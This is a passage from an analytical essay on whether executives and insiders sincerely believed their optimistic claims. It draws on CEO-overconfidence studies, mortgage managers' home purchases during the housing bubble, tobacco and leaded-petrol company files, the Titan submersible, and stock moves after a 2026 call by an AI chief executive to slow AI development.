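In the duopoly model, an overconfident manager helps his firm because competitors see his bias and cut back. Most studies of chief executives cover only the executives' own firms, so they can't test whether rivals cut back. Galasso and Simcoe's result on competition doesn't settle the question either. If firms hired overconfident managers to intimidate rivals, the benefit should be greatest where rivalry is strongest, but their model predicts the same pattern without intimidation.

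Yilmaz studied changes of chief executive at S&P 500 firms between 1996 and 2006. She compared the share prices of each firm and its closest competitor around the announcement with what they would normally have been. The more overconfident the new executive was, the more the firm's shares fell and the more its competitor's rose. This is the opposite of what the quantity duopoly model predicts.

The reaction could fit a market in which firms compete on price and the new manager is far too optimistic. If one manager in the earlier price example overrates demand by 40 instead of 10, he charges 88, sells 48 units and earns 4,224, while his rival earns 5,184. With accurate beliefs he would sell 66.7 units and earn more. His firm should therefore lose sales, but in a separate analysis Yilmaz found that firms with more overconfident executives had better sales than others in their industry. A simpler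 explanation is that investors expected the new executive to overinvest and overpay for acquisitions, which would produce growth without profit and would not harm his competitors.

Share prices reflect only what investors expected, and investors may have misjudged the new executive or not known that he was overconfident. Still, Yilmaz's results give the commitment theory little support. The better sales are consistent with rivals retreating, but they don't show that any rival cut its output, investment or research in response to the hire. A direct test would measure those decisions in industries with only a few competitors.

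### Selection or effect

Firms with overconfident chief executives may differ from other firms because of the executive or because certain firms choose such people. Li found in *Manager Attribute and CEO Selection* that boards tend to replace a fired chief executive with one whose confidence is accurate, and a retiring one with someone of the same type. Li also found that overconfident executives are overrepresented in innovative industries. Yilmaz found that an overconfident successor was more likely if the outgoing executive was overconfident, and less likely if the board had more outsiders. Ding (2023) found that overconfident executives who left a firm were more likely to become chief executive of another, and did so sooner. These findings fit the view that overconfidence helps people get jobs, whether or not it improves their performance.

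The option measure also creates a selection problem. Galasso and Simcoe could classify only 304 of their 627 executives, because the others had served too briefly or their share price had never risen by 67 per cent. Suppose half of all bold executives get 40 patents and a soaring share price, while the other half get no patents and a falling price. Cautious executives all get 20 patents and a price rise of 70 per cent. Both groups average 20 patents, but the measure drops the bold executives who failed, so bold executives appear to produce twice as many patents as cautious ones. Galasso and Simcoe's results held up when they counted unclassified executives as not overconfident, but that doesn't solve the problem, because it would put the bold executives who failed in the cautious group.

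Matching each firm with a similar one, as Giebel and colleagues did, accounts only for differences that appear in the data. Comparing the same firm before and after a change of leader is better because it also removes the effect of anything about the firm that stays constant. Galasso and Simcoe found 28 cases in which an overconfident executive replaced one who was not known to be overconfident. Citation-weighted patents then rose by 55 per cent more than they did when the new executive was not overconfident. Unweighted patent counts rose by 17 per cent more, a difference that could be due to chance.

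Even with this design, Galasso and Simcoe can't rule out that the board had already decided on a new direction and picked a bold leader to pursue it. Patenting jumped in the same year as the change, which seems early for new research to have produced patents. The evidence from another of their tests is mixed. Patents were significantly higher only after an executive had first held on to his options too long, which they take as evidence that innovation doesn't cause overconfidence. But if overconfidence is a permanent trait, it should have raised patenting before then too.

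Giebel and colleagues found that firms with an overconfident executive were more likely to belong to a cartel in the future, but overconfidence was not reliably linked to past membership. Cartel activity declined after these executives left, especially if the board forced them out. The decline after forced departures is weak evidence that overconfidence mattered, however, because a board may dismiss an executive when it learns about the cartel, which would end the cartel whether or not he was overconfident.

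Studying laws that affect many firms at once avoids some of these problems, because no board chooses the timing. *Harnessing CEO Overconfidence* uses the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which tightened the oversight of American listed companies. Overconfident executives invested less after the act, and their firms performed better. This suggests that overconfidence had been costing those firms money and that outside checks reduced the losses. It doesn't show that the firms would have done better still with executives who weren't overconfident.

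### Founders raising money

There is less evidence about founders. Galasso and Simcoe note that research on entrepreneurs has mostly used overconfidence to explain why they persist despite a low chance of success, and has paid less attention to its practical effects. The option measure is of little use for founders of private companies. They can rarely sell their shares at a market price, so keeping the shares is weak evidence of what they believe.

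The results for chief executives don't transfer easily to founders either. Yilmaz cites research showing that overconfident executives of established firms raise outside money less often than others, because they think investors undervalue their firms. A founder whose company has no profits has to ask for outside money. The suppliers in Phua and colleagues' study are perhaps the closest equivalent to a founder's investors, because they risk their own money on someone else's plan. The executive's personal stake influenced these suppliers, but his media statements did not.

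To show that bold projections help founders raise money, a study would have to compare the forecasts of founders who got funding with those of founders who were turned down. To show that the projections also help companies succeed, it would have to follow the funded companies until they succeeded or failed, and compare them with equally good companies whose founders had promised less. Using only the records of successful start-ups would repeat the mistake of counting only the bold executives whose share price went up.

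## What mortgage insiders believed during the housing bubble

House prices in 20 large American metropolitan areas doubled between 2000 and 2006, then fell by more than 30 per cent by the end of 2011. During the boom, banks bundled mortgages together and sold investors claims on the borrowers' repayments, a business called securitisation. The people who ran it received large bonuses while the boom lasted, so they had a reason to sound optimistic whatever they thought. In August 2007, Joseph Cassano of the insurer AIG told investors that he couldn't imagine a reasonable scenario in which the company would lose a dollar on its mortgage-linked deals. He may have believed this or only sounded confident. As with share options, what such people did with their own money is better evidence of what they believed.

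### Managers who bought homes

Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014), in *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, tested whether people in securitisation knew that a housing crisis was likely and imminent. They drew 400 middle managers from the registration list for the industry's largest conference, held in Las Vegas in early 2006. Most were vice-presidents or managing directors who traded mortgage securities or had to understand their prices, so they were closer to the mortgage market than their chief executives.

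The first comparison group was 400 analysts who followed the shares of large companies other than homebuilders. They worked for similar firms and also earned more during the boom. The second group was 400 lawyers who didn't specialise in property, matched to the managers by age and place of work. Public records showed which homes each person bought and sold between 2000 and 2010.

Managers' own home purchases and sales are a useful test of what they believed about house prices, because a home is a large part of most people's wealth. Managers may keep their company's shares out of loyalty, but owning a home has little to do with pleasing an employer. A manager who knew that prices were about to crash should have sold homes in 2004–2006, or at least not bought more.

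| | Securitisation managers | Equity analysts | Lawyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homes sold and not replaced, 2004–2006, per 100 homeowners | 9.4 | 13.4 | 11.3 |
| Second homes bought and moves to a more expensive home, 2004–2006, per 100 homeowners | 29.1 | 21.6 | 19.8 |
| Average price of homes bought in 2004–2006, as a multiple of income | 3.4 | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| Effect of buying and selling on returns, 2000–2010, in percentage points | −3.8 | −2.0 | −2.0 |

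The managers bought more and sold less than either group, though some of these gaps could be due to chance. The clearest gap was in 2005, when managers made 6.8 more purchases per 100 homeowners than analysts, after adjusting for age and whether people already owned several homes. The gap between managers and analysts was also larger in Southern California than around New York, even though the Californian bubble was much bigger.

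Cheng and colleagues tested whether the managers might have bought homes despite expecting a crash. The managers could have left the risk with their lenders by borrowing heavily, but they borrowed the usual 80 per cent or so of the price, and they didn't favour states where lenders find it hard to pursue a defaulter's other assets. They might also have bought because they were richer. The average income on their mortgage applications rose from about $246,000 in 2000–2003 to $339,000 in 2004–2006. If they had known that this wouldn't last, they should have bought homes that were cheap relative to their incomes, but they didn't. In 2007 and 2008, they sold the homes they had bought in the boom faster than the other groups. Those who had lost their jobs seem to account for most of the difference, so they had probably expected their high incomes to continue.

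The last row of the table compares each group's returns with what its members would have earned by keeping the homes they owned in 2000. All three groups lost by trading. After adjustment for age, the managers did 2.7 points worse than the analysts. That gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but the gap between the managers and the lawyers could easily be due to chance. Managers at firms that issued mortgage securities lost 7.2 points by trading, compared with 1.6 at firms that invested in them. The issuers should have been the most likely to know if the securities were worse than their ratings. Managers at the firms whose shares fell most in the crisis lost 7.7 points, compared with 1.3 at the firms that did best.

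These results rule out the idea that the typical manager foresaw an imminent crash and acted on it in their own housing decisions. They don't show that managers were more deluded than other wealthy people, since the lawyers behaved similarly. The averages could also hide a few managers who foresaw the crash, and anyone who had already left the business in disgust would not have been at the conference.

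The home purchases also don't show what the managers thought of the loans they handled, because the managers weren't subprime borrowers (people with poor credit records) themselves. In e-mails that came out in later lawsuits, people who put together mortgage securities called the securities garbage. Someone who wrote such an e-mail could still have bought a beach house if he thought that defaults would stay in poorer districts. He might also have bet against housing in ways that public records don't show, though this was difficult. Attempts to create markets for insuring against falling house prices had attracted few traders, and betting against homebuilders' shares is expensive and only a rough substitute.

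### Chief executives who kept their shares

Fahlenbrach and Stulz (2010), in *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis*, studied the chief executives of 95 American banks. At the end of 2006, the median executive held $35.6 million in shares and options in his own bank, and the typical stake was about eight times annual pay. James Cayne held $1.06 billion in Bear Stearns and Richard Fuld held $911.5 million in Lehman Brothers, both of which collapsed in 2008.

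More than three quarters of the executives reported no share sales in 2007 or 2008, and a search of insiders' trading records found none who had hedged against a fall. The average executive started with shares worth $61.5 million and lost $31.5 million on them, though the median loss was $5.1 million. Most of their options were also no longer worth exercising. Fahlenbrach and Stulz conclude that the crisis surprised the executives, because they could have avoided much of this if they had seen it coming.

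Having more to lose didn't make bank chief executives more careful, or at least their care didn't help. Where the chief executive's stake was one standard deviation larger, the bank's shares returned 9.6 percentage points less during the crisis. One possible reason is that confident executives both keep more of their shares and take more risks. Many of these bank chiefs kept options they could have cashed in, which is the usual sign of an overconfident executive.

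### Executives who sold early

Peydró, Akin and Marin (2016), in *Anticipating the Financial Crisis*, looked at an earlier period, from January 2005 to March 2006, just before house prices peaked. They argue that insiders who expect a crash sell well in advance and then stop, because selling more would attract attention or because they fear prosecution. A lack of sales in 2007 would therefore be weak evidence that insiders did not expect the crash.

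*Was the Financial Crisis Anticipated?*, published by the Institute for New Economic Thinking, concludes that bank insiders understood the risks and "were not simply over-optimistic". In its sample of 170 banks, larger increases in share sales by the top five executives predicted lower returns on the bank's shares between July 2007 and December 2008. Where the increase was one standard deviation larger, the shares returned 7.3 percentage points less, or 13.3 points less among banks with above-average exposure to property. Sales by independent directors and more junior officers, who presumably knew less, did not significantly predict returns. Sales between July 2006 and June 2007 didn't predict returns either, which fits the argument about timing.

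The evidence for a general rush to sell is weak. On average, the top executives sold shares worth 0.29 per cent of their bank over those 15 months, only 0.04 points more than in the previous 12, so their monthly rate of selling didn't rise. The argument rests on differences in sales between banks, which suggest that executives at the riskiest banks knew their shares were less safe than other banks' shares, but not that they foresaw a national collapse. Peter Cziraki's study of insider trading found no link between sales in 2005 and returns in the crisis. Peydró and colleagues attribute this to its smaller sample and different methods.

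Individual cases are also hard to interpret. Lehman's chief executive raised $20 million by selling shares in 2004 and $98 million in 2005. The sales suggest he was getting out, but a year later he still had a stake worth more than nine times what he had sold in 2005. He also took home about $461 million between 2000 and 2008, so a bet that ruined the firm may still have left him rich. Bhagat and Bolton (2011), in *Bank Executive Compensation And Capital Requirements Reform*, describe the managerial incentives hypothesis, which holds that pay schemes led executives to take risks that benefited them at the expense of long-term shareholders, but an executive with such incentives can still be sincerely optimistic.

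After house prices peaked, the banks with the heaviest insider selling didn't cut their debt, their exposure to property or their dividends any more than other banks did. If the sellers did see the danger, they protected themselves but didn't change how the bank was run, as someone only projecting confidence would do. Peydró and colleagues suggest that the executives may have lacked the power to change course, or that no bank wanted to pull back alone.

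### Expecting a crash without knowing when

A homeowner can expect a crash and still be right, given his beliefs, to keep his house. If he thinks that each year prices have a 20 per cent chance of falling 30 per cent and will otherwise rise 10 per cent, he puts the chance of a crash within five years at 67 per cent. But he also expects an average gain of 2 per cent in the coming year, so he keeps the house, and he makes the same decision every year until the crash comes.

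He would expect to lose money by staying only if he put the chance of a crash in the coming year above 25 per cent, and the cost of moving would raise that threshold. If he stays, we learn only that he put the chance below the threshold, not whether he put it at 2 per cent or 20. Cheng and colleagues therefore give more weight to purchases than to failures to sell, because a doubter who can't time the crash can still avoid buying a second home.

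Share sales are also ambiguous because insiders sell to diversify or raise cash, and their reports to the regulator don't give the reason.

The managers could have been wrong about housing without being overconfident. Cheng and colleagues leave open the possibility that someone who weighed all the available information correctly would also have missed the bubble. In that case, the managers were unlucky, and their optimism was reasonable given the information available in 2005.

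### How denial spreads

If many insiders were sincere, their optimism needs an explanation, because they had better information than most people and a lot to lose. In the laboratory, people talk themselves into beliefs that help them persuade others. In *Groupthink*, Bénabou (2013) proposes a different motive, that bad news is unpleasant to live with. In the model, everyone receives the same public news and chooses how to interpret and remember it. People feel hope or dread about the future, and ignoring bad news spares them the dread but leads them into worse decisions.

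In a simplified example, ignoring bad news can be contagious. Two managers learn that the mortgages their firm is buying are bad. Each can face the news and stop buying, or ignore it and carry on, which costs him 1 and his colleague 4. A manager who faces the news also dreads any loss he expects, and the dread is half as bad as the loss. He is better off facing the news if his colleague stops buying, but better off ignoring it if his colleague carries on, because he then bears 5 in losses instead of 4 in losses and 2 in dread.

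If the colleague stops, a manager loses nothing by facing the news and 1 by ignoring it, so he faces it. If the colleague carries on, he loses 6 by facing the news (the loss of 4 plus 2 for dread) and 5 by ignoring it, so he ignores it too. Both managers may therefore face the news and lose nothing, or both may ignore it and lose 5 each. Neither has a reason to change alone, which Bénabou calls "Mutually Assured Delusion".

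Bénabou finds that wishful thinking limits itself, rather than spreading, when one person's delusion helps the others. Suppose the two managers are instead developing a product that will sell less well than they hoped, and each gains if the other keeps working hard on it. A manager whose colleague is still working has better prospects, so he gains less by ignoring the truth. Shared optimism can then be useful for morale, but a firm deciding how much dissent to allow will find it difficult to tell useful optimism from harmful optimism.

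Rank also affects whether people face bad news. If a subordinate carries on despite the news but his mistakes make his boss lose only 1, the boss loses 1.5 in total by facing the news and 2 by ignoring it, so he faces it. But a boss who carries on can still make his subordinate lose 4 and push him into denial. Bénabou finds that both realism and denial spread from leaders to their subordinates.

The example assumes that a manager can't escape his colleague's mistakes. If he could sell his stake, he would have no loss to dread and no reason to ignore the danger. That might explain how top executives with shares to sell could see a danger that middle managers, whose jobs depended on the boom, did not, though neither study of bank insiders tests this. Managers at the worst-hit firms did worst with their own homes. Contagious denial would produce this pattern, but so would hiring optimists in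 the first place, and the records of home sales can't distinguish between the two explanations.

The remedy depends on which account is right. Peydró and colleagues argue that if executives understood the risks, rules that make their banks bear more of the losses, such as higher capital requirements, should restrain them. Cheng and colleagues warn that changing how bankers are paid may not prevent the next crisis if the working environment encourages groupthink.

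## What company files show in disputes over dangerous products

Home purchases and share sales show only indirectly what bankers believed. Lawsuits and public inquiries sometimes produce more direct evidence in a firm's internal memos, letters and recordings, which anyone can then compare with what the firm told the public.

Company files may contain evidence that someone believed a product was dangerous and hid it, that they sincerely believed it was safe, or that their doubt about the danger was motivated. A person who has a reason to hope that a danger isn't real may demand more proof of it than they would of anything else, or avoid looking for evidence. They aren't lying, because they have persuaded themselves. People in the same firm can differ in this way, and one person can be sincere about one fact and lie about another.

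Motivated doubt differs from what *The science of spin* calls "manufactured doubt", which means deliberately misrepresenting the evidence to further an agenda. A firm can manufacture doubt even if hardly any of its employees share it.

### Tobacco

German researchers published studies in 1939 and 1943 in which most lung cancer patients were smokers. According to *The hazards of smoking and the benefits of cessation*, scientists writing in English seldom cited these studies until much later. *Social Studies of Science and denialism* dates the first solid evidence to 1950. In 1953, Claude Teague, a chemist at the cigarette maker R.J. Reynolds, reviewed the research for the company and concluded that clinical studies tended to confirm a link between heavy smoking and lung cancer.

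The firms denied this in public. In January 1954, they placed an advertisement in more than 400 newspapers saying that there was no proof that cigarettes caused lung cancer and that they believed their products were not harmful. The same year, they set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee. According to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*, the public relations executive John W. Hill had convinced the companies' chief executives that supporting science was better than shunning it, because they could use it to amplify the sceptics.

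Most of the tobacco industry's own researchers accepted that smoking was harmful. Three scientists from the British industry visited American companies and laboratories in 1958 and reported that everyone they met, with one exception, believed smoking was a cause of lung cancer. In 1963, Addison Yeaman, the chief lawyer of Brown & Williamson, wrote that nicotine was addictive and that the company was in the business of selling it. A 1969 memo from the same company contains the line "Doubt is our product". In 1972, Fred Panzer of the Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobbying body, described the industry's strategy over nearly 20 years as creating doubt about the health charge without denying it.

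Yeaman and Panzer clearly knew more than their industry admitted. The chief executives of 1954 are harder to classify. The strongest evidence was then only four years old and mostly statistical, so some of them may have talked themselves into doubting it. Clarence Cook Little, the geneticist who became the research committee's scientific director, was probably sincere, since he had believed that cancer was largely hereditary long before the firms hired him.

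In 2006, the American federal judge Gladys Kessler ruled that the tobacco companies had conspired for about half a century to deceive the public about the dangers and addictiveness of smoking. An appeal court upheld most of her ruling in 2009. *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* describes a 1989 planning document, written for a large British-based company, which shows that firms knew their voluntary agreements with governments were ineffective. They promoted these agreements anyway, to prevent binding rules and gain credibility.

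Historians disagree about when people could no longer honestly doubt that smoking was dangerous. Those who have testified for the tobacco companies argue that the public had long heard about the danger, and that scientists were still debating the proof in the 1950s. Robert Proctor and Allan Brandt, who have testified against the companies, reply that the evidence was already strong by then and that the industry prolonged the appearance of a debate. The executives of 1954 look much more sincere if the first account is right.

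### Leaded petrol

General Motors began promoting tetraethyl lead, an additive that stops engines from knocking, in the early 1920s. The makers knew from the start that the pure liquid was dangerous. In 1922, Pierre du Pont, whose family firm later manufactured it, described it in a letter as very poisonous if absorbed through the skin. Thomas Midgley, the General Motors engineer who discovered its use, took time off in 1923 to recover from lead poisoning.

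In October 1924, the additive poisoned a group of workers at a refinery in Bayway, New Jersey. According to *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline*, 80 per cent of those affected had convulsions and five died. Within days, Midgley washed his hands in the liquid and inhaled its vapour in front of reporters to show that it was safe. He knew that the liquid could make people ill, and he knew from experience how much exposure he could survive, so his demonstration was weaker evidence of sincerity than taking a personal risk usually is.

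The danger to the public was less clear. When the Surgeon General asked about it in 1922, Midgley replied that ordinary streets would probably contain too little lead to detect, but admitted that nobody had done any experiments. *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century* quotes an April 1925 speech by the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson, who predicted that the poisoning would develop so slowly that leaded petrol would be "in nearly universal use" before anyone noticed.

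At a government hearing the following month, the makers' medical adviser, Robert Kehoe, argued that the country should discard such a useful product only on the basis of facts, not opinions. This put the burden of proof on the critics, while the makers paid for much of the research. Production resumed after a brief pause. For the next four decades, Kehoe maintained that lead occurs naturally in the body, that the body gets rid of it as fast as it comes in, and that it does no harm below a certain level. In 1965, the geochemist Clair Patterson objected that the people whose lead levels Kehoe regarded as normal had already absorbed lead from industry.

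Kehoe's position looks more like motivated doubt than concealment. He published his data and defended his views against critics, but his standard of proof suited the firms that funded him. Many scientists with no stake were also unconvinced. *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead* recalls that when the US Environmental Protection Agency proposed limits in 1972, it struggled to find scientists who would publicly support them. The agency went ahead because it read the law as allowing precautions without irrefutable evidence of harm, the opposite of Kehoe's rule.

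Historians also differ on how much of this was deceit. David Rosner and Gerald Markowitz emphasise that companies pressed ahead in the 1920s over the objections of public health experts. In *The Polluters*, Howard (2011) reviews Ross and Amter's broader history of industrial pollution and finds its most interesting characters to be the polluters' helpers, often well-meaning scientists who "simply thought they knew best". That description fits Kehoe better than it fits Midgley in front of the reporters.

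### The Titan submersible

In the tobacco and petrol disputes, the people who made reassuring statements were mostly not the ones harmed. Stockton Rush, the chief executive of OceanGate, died with his four companions on 18 June 2023 when the company's submersible, the Titan, imploded on its way to the wreck of the Titanic with him as pilot. Deep-diving submersibles usually have a spherical hull of steel or titanium, but the middle of the Titan's hull was a carbon fibre cylinder.

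The U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of the Marine Board of Investigation* (2025) describes the warnings Rush received. In January 2018, his director of marine operations, whom Good Morning America names as David Lochridge, listed 26 components that needed attention and asked for more tests of the hull. The two men met for two hours the next day, and Rush recorded the meeting. According to Aerossurance's *OceanGate Titan*, he told Lochridge that "there has to be some confidence in senior management". OceanGate fired Lochridge four days later, and sued him after he complained to a federal agency. That spring, more than 20 specialists signed a letter urging Rush to follow the industry's safety practices.

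In April 2019, an experienced submersible pilot who dived with Rush heard cracking sounds like gunshots from one part of the hull. He wrote to Rush that the sounds pointed to a defect. Rush replied that he planned up to five more dives to collect data. The engineering director refused to approve a trip to the Titanic, and at the end of May a pilot found a crack about four feet long on the inside of the hull.

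OceanGate knowingly concealed the crack. The engineering director told the chief operating officer that the hull was beyond safe repair. A few weeks later, the chief operating officer wrote to customers that the expedition was off because the support ship had withdrawn. His letter did not mention the crack, and it claimed that the company had been "very open about our testing". A former trainee pilot testified that staff had orders to keep the crack secret. OceanGate fired the engineering director in July. Investigators also found that Rush had exaggerated the number of test dives on the replacement hull and had got a captain's licence by overstating the Titan's tonnage.

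But Rush seems to have believed that the hull would hold. He said that sensors listening for cracking would give ample warning if a hull that had gone quiet became noisy again. The hull did become noisy again after a dive in July 2022. Readings of its deformation had also changed, but OceanGate plotted them against time instead of depth, which hid the change. The Coast Guard concluded that noticing the increase in noise did not require much engineering expertise. It attributed Rush's decision to carry on to financial pressure, operational demands and overconfidence in the design.

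Other investigators support the view that OceanGate did not know how dangerous the Titan was. Fatimah (2025), in *Titan sub imploded due to engineering flaws*, reports that the US National Transportation Safety Board found that the company did not know the Titan was damaged. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Marine transportation safety investigation report M23A0169* concluded that OceanGate did not know how long the hull would last, and that power dynamics and psychological factors had hindered its handling of risk. Rush was partly responsible for this ignorance, since he had lost or dismissed the people best able to correct it. OceanGate had no engineering director in 2023, and in 2019 it had fired the one whose refusal led Rush to run more tests.

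We can't tell exactly how risky Rush thought the dives were from his presence on board. At a 1 per cent chance of disaster per dive, he would have faced about a 10 per cent chance of dying over ten dives, which some explorers would accept. Six days before the accident, after the Titan had slammed repeatedly against its launch platform for most of an hour, two passengers asked whether the hull might have cracked. Rush told them that the submersible was basically "indestructible", which implies a risk lower than 1 per cent.

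Stockton Rush's successes may have misled him too. When he took the first hull to almost 4,000 metres in December 2018, OceanGate announced that the dive had "completely" validated its engineering. But the Canadian investigators think that damage built up with each dive. If so, each safe return made him more confident even though the next dive would be more dangerous.

The Coast Guard found that OceanGate's need to look fully operational to keep its investors' funding directly affected its decisions in 2023. Rush had also lent the company significant amounts of his own money. His confidence helped OceanGate take customers to the Titanic in 2021 and 2022, but those dives, which made the company look successful, were also wearing out the hull.

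Some of the evidence against him comes from people he had fired, and not everyone agreed with them. Associated Press' *Mission specialist for Titan sub owner tells Coast Guard* (2024) reports that Renata Rojas testified that the company's staff were competent people who wanted to "make dreams come true". But Lochridge's report and the recording of the meeting date from five years before the accident, so hindsight can't have shaped them.

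### What separated sincere optimists from false ones

| Case | Evidence at the time | Harm to the optimists | Most likely state of mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tobacco | strong from the 1950s, and accepted by most company scientists | only if they smoked, and decades later | concealment by lawyers and publicists; possibly motivated doubt among executives at first |
| Leaded petrol | clear for workers by 1924, disputed for the public until the 1970s | little more than to anyone else | concealment of the danger in handling it; motivated doubt about exhaust |
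| Titan | repeated warnings from 2018, a cracked hull in 2019 | death | sincere belief in the hull; concealment of the crack |
| Mortgages | warning signs, but no clear date for a crash | lost savings, shares and jobs | mostly sincere among middle managers; disputed among top executives |

Unclear evidence makes sincere optimism easier. Kehoe could defend his position for decades because lead harmed the public slowly and nobody had a truly unexposed group for comparison. In the mortgage business, even someone who saw the danger could not say when prices would fall, and middle managers bought homes for themselves near the peak. Tobacco scientists had much clearer results, and most of them concluded that smoking was harmful.

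The Titan doesn't fit this pattern, because Rush knew that one hull had cracked and still believed in the next one. The difference may be that he was exposed to the harm himself. A tobacco executive could accept that cigarettes killed people and go on selling them at little risk to himself, but someone who knew that the Titan would implode would not have boarded it. We should therefore expect people who would bear the harm themselves either to leave or to sincerely believe that the product is safe. ABC News' *A key employee who called the Titan unsafe will testify* reports that OceanGate's former engineering director, Tony Nissen, had refused to pilot the submersible.

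Rush was sincere but no safer than a liar would have been, and the bank chiefs who kept their shares until the crisis were no more careful. One reason, according to Bénabou's model of groupthink, may be that people who can't escape a loss have the most to gain emotionally from ignoring it. Rush could have stopped diving only by giving up his company and the money he had put into it.

We have only four cases, and they differ in many other ways, so we can't isolate the effect of exposure. Rush also made the decisions, received the warnings and spoke to the customers himself. In the tobacco firms, chemists, lawyers and publicists divided this work among themselves, so an executive could leave the science to others.

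### Which files survive

Most of these files are public only because of a setback for the firm. *The Policy Dystopia Model* (Smith and McDaniel, 2016) describes how a leak released a few thousand tobacco documents in 1994 and a legal settlement with 46 American states released millions more in 1998. The companies still withheld key documents as legally privileged or confidential, including drafts of presentations to a scientific committee, according to *Tobacco Company Efforts to Influence the Food and Drug Administration-Commissioned Institute*.

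The Titan record also has gaps. The Coast Guard could not force people outside the United States to hand over video footage, and it could not recover any data from the wrecked computer that held the 2023 hull readings. OceanGate could not find any of the 12 incident reports mentioned in its logs.

Concealment probably looks more common in surviving files than it is. Lawyers for injured customers look for damaging memos, and people who believe their firm's advertisements rarely write to each other to say so. But cautious people who are hiding something may discuss it only by telephone or with a lawyer.

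Files from failed firms also make ignored warnings look like stronger evidence than they are. Suppose engineers at 100 firms warn that a product is unsafe, every chief executive overrules them, and the engineers are right in ten cases. Investigators open the files of those ten firms and find an ignored warning in each. Nobody reads the files of the other 90, where the chief executive also ignored a warning but nothing happened.

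## How investors have responded to statements about AI catastrophe

Company files usually become public years after the events, but investors respond to a leader's words within hours. If investors reward leaders who play down catastrophe risk, shares in AI companies should do better after reassuring statements than after alarming ones.

Some people claim the opposite, that talk of danger sells the product. Axios' *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries* describes their reasoning that a model that could threaten humanity must be very capable, and that companies and governments will have to buy AI to defend themselves against it. Mandeep Singh, who heads technology research at Bloomberg Intelligence, told Axios that a company wants this kind of attention when it is presenting itself to investors before a listing.

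Other investors doubt that such talk helps. Investor Paul Kedrosky told Axios that some fear it will backfire because the White House might take a stake in the company and dilute other shareholders. Michael Burry, who bet against American housing before the 2008 crisis, called the warnings "hype and puffery" and a cover for slowing growth, according to The Straits Times' *Global AI stocks tumble as industry's biggest names sound the alarm* (2026). Revenue at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, doesn't fit his claim about slowing growth. It reached $17 billion in the latest quarter, nearly seven times its total for the first nine months of 2025, according to finanzen.at's *Anthropic Stock Has Risen 4 Days in a Row* (2026).

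A single warning can also push a share price in several directions. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in one essay that AI could soon do enormous damage and that companies should therefore slow down. The first claim implies that the product is powerful, and the second that companies will buy fewer chips and release new models later.

### The first trading day after Amodei's essay

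Amodei published the essay on Saturday 12 September. He called on AI companies to improve their most advanced models more slowly, and warned that within six to twelve months AI agents could be able to take over the entire internet. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI agreed with him. Stock markets were closed until Monday, so Monday's prices were the first to reflect all these statements.

| Shares | Change at the close on 14 September |
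|---|---|
| PHLX index of chip companies | −5.9% |
| Nvidia | −3.4% |
| Micron | more than −5% |
| SoftBank (in Tokyo) | −10.7% |
| SpaceX | −2% |
| Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta | +2% or more each |
| CrowdStrike (cybersecurity) | +14% |
| S&P 500 | −0.5% |

The figures come from The Wall Street Journal's *AI Leaders Are Calling for a Slowdown*, AP's *AI stocks drop, but the rest of Wall Street holds steadier* and The Standard's *Wall Street ends down, calls for AI slowdown pummel chipmakers* (2026). Other suppliers fell further than Nvidia. Arm, Marvell and Applied Materials lost between 7.1 and 9.7 per cent, according to dpa-AFX's *ROUNDUP/Aktien New York Schluss* (2026), and three hardware companies in the S&P 500 lost at least 12 per cent. But more shares in the index rose than fell. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings* (2026) reports that the technology sector lost 1.67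 per cent while communication services, which includes Alphabet and Meta, gained 2.79 per cent. But Amazon, another big cloud company, was down in morning trading.

Investors had other bad news that day. Brent crude, the main international oil price, rose 1 per cent to $105.68 a barrel because of fighting in the Middle East. The interest rate on ten-year American government bonds touched 5 per cent for the first time in nearly three years, and traders put the chance that the Federal Reserve would raise rates on Wednesday at about 90 per cent. High interest rates make future profits worth less today, which hurts technology shares in particular.

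To allow for such news, researchers use event studies, which compare share prices with what would be normal, as Yilmaz did for changes of chief executive. If chip shares usually move twice as far as the S&P 500, they should fall by 1 per cent when the index falls by 0.5 per cent, so a fall of 5.9 per cent leaves 4.9 points unexplained. Oil and interest rates had also changed little by the close, with the ten-year rate at 4.98 per cent, up from 4.96 on Friday. These changes could explain a weak day for the market, but not why chipmakers fell while three of their biggest customers rose.

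This rough calculation doesn't separate the effect of the warnings from that of investors' existing doubts about chip shares. Burgess, Hsu and Yokoyama (2026, *Anthropic's AI warning may weigh on chip stocks, but trade seen intact*) reported the day before that chip shares had fallen 14 per cent since June. Even after Monday's losses, they were up 57 per cent for the year. Art Hogan, a strategist at B. Riley Wealth, told The Wall Street Journal that anyone looking for a reason to sell some of these shares had got a good one over the weekend.

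### Fear of catastrophe or fear of lower spending

Investors who had become more afraid of a catastrophe would have had no reason to buy Microsoft shares. If they instead expected AI companies to spend less, they would have sold shares in the companies that supply the equipment and might have bought shares in those that pay for it.

Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, made this argument to Roytburg (2026), in *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here*. He said that if progress slows, the cloud companies can stop building data centres and collect the returns on those they already have. Suppose a cloud company earns $200 billion a year in revenue, spends $100 billion on running costs and $90 billion on new data centres, and keeps $10 billion. If it halves its building, it keeps $55 billion. Even if its revenue then falls by $10 billion, it keeps $45 billion, while its suppliers lose half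 their orders. Luria compared this to Amazon's decision to build fewer warehouses after the pandemic, which caused its cash flow to surge.

Investors may have had other reasons to prefer certain companies. Dan Ives, another analyst, argued that Meta and other developers could catch up if OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down. Investors had also feared that AI would take customers from software companies, and shares in some of those companies now recovered, with Autodesk rising 7.8 per cent and Intuit 5.5 per cent. Investors could have acted for any of these reasons without changing their minds about the chance of a catastrophe.

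Cybersecurity shares show the clearest reaction to danger. CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and Okta gained between 12 and 14 per cent, presumably because investors expected customers to spend more on protection against AI hackers. Danger is supposed to sell AI in the same way, but here the gains went to companies that sell protection. Customers can also pay to reduce the risk of hacking, which isn't true of extinction.

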